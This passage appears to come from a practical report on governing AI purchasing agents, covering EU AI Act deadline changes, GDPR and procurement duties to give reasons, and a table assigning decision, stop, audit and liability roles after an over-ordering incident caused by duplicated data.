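The deadlines have also changed. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for safety components of regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Article 86 depends on the same classification as the main duties but is in a different chapter, so a company with an Annex III system should confirm separately when people can start to use the right it grants.

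### Reasons owed to people, companies and bidders

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Because the regulation protects natural persons, a supplier that is a limited company has no such right when an agent drops it, but a self-employed driver whom a routing agent stops hiring may well have one. The retailer's supplier file should therefore record which suppliers are individuals, and decisions to drop them should go to someone who can change the outcome.

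A private buyer can generally choose a supplier without giving reasons, unless it has promised them in a contract or the choice breaks another law, such as a ban on discrimination. Public buyers have less freedom. For contracts above certain values, Article 55 of the EU's public procurement directive (2014/24/EU) entitles an unsuccessful bidder to the reasons for its rejection within 15 days of asking. If its bid was admissible, it can also learn the winner's name and the relative advantages of the winning bid. The authority may withhold details if disclosing them would harm legitimate commercial interests. EU rules normally require a wait of at least ten days between announcing the award and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the award.

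An agent that ranks bids for a public hospital must therefore record reasons that match the criteria the hospital published in advance. SHAP contributions are not enough if they attribute the ranking to inputs outside those criteria. An explanation that an LLM writes after the ranking is also not enough unless somebody has checked that it describes how the bids were scored. A public buyer would be wise to have the agent score each bid on each criterion separately, have a person confirm the scores, and let ordinary software add them up.

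Routine reorders are different, even in a public hospital. An order for more gloves under an existing contract with a single supplier has no losing bidders. If duplicated data leads the hospital to buy too many, it may have to account to its auditors for the wasted public money, but it does not have to explain the order to a competitor.

### Dividing the duties in the example

The retailer can assign these duties before the agent starts work. The figure of 20 orders below is only a starting point.

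| Duty | Who has it | What would have happened in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The agent up to 150 units and a planner up to 450, but the head of purchasing if more than 20 orders rise for the same reason | The head of purchasing answers one question, whether demand has really doubled, instead of a planner answering 200 |
| Stop | Any planner on duty, without asking permission | The planner holds the whole batch and phones the shops |
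| Investigate | An internal auditor who reports to the board and did not design the controls | The data service and the vendor hand over their logs within five working days |
| Pay the supplier | The retailer | It gives notice the same day, asks to cancel the excess and pays for what it cannot cancel |
| Bear the final loss | The data service and the vendor for the duties they accepted, and the purchasing budget for the rest | The planner pays nothing |

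Suppose the supplier refuses to cancel anything. The data service has accepted liability of up to $50,000 for sending unlabelled duplicates. The vendor has accepted liability of up to $60,000, including for excess stock, for failing to run a promised check. If both broke their promises, the retailer can recover at most $110,000 of the $143,000. The remaining $33,000 comes out of the budget of the head of purchasing, who has the authority to repair the import program and hire a second planner.
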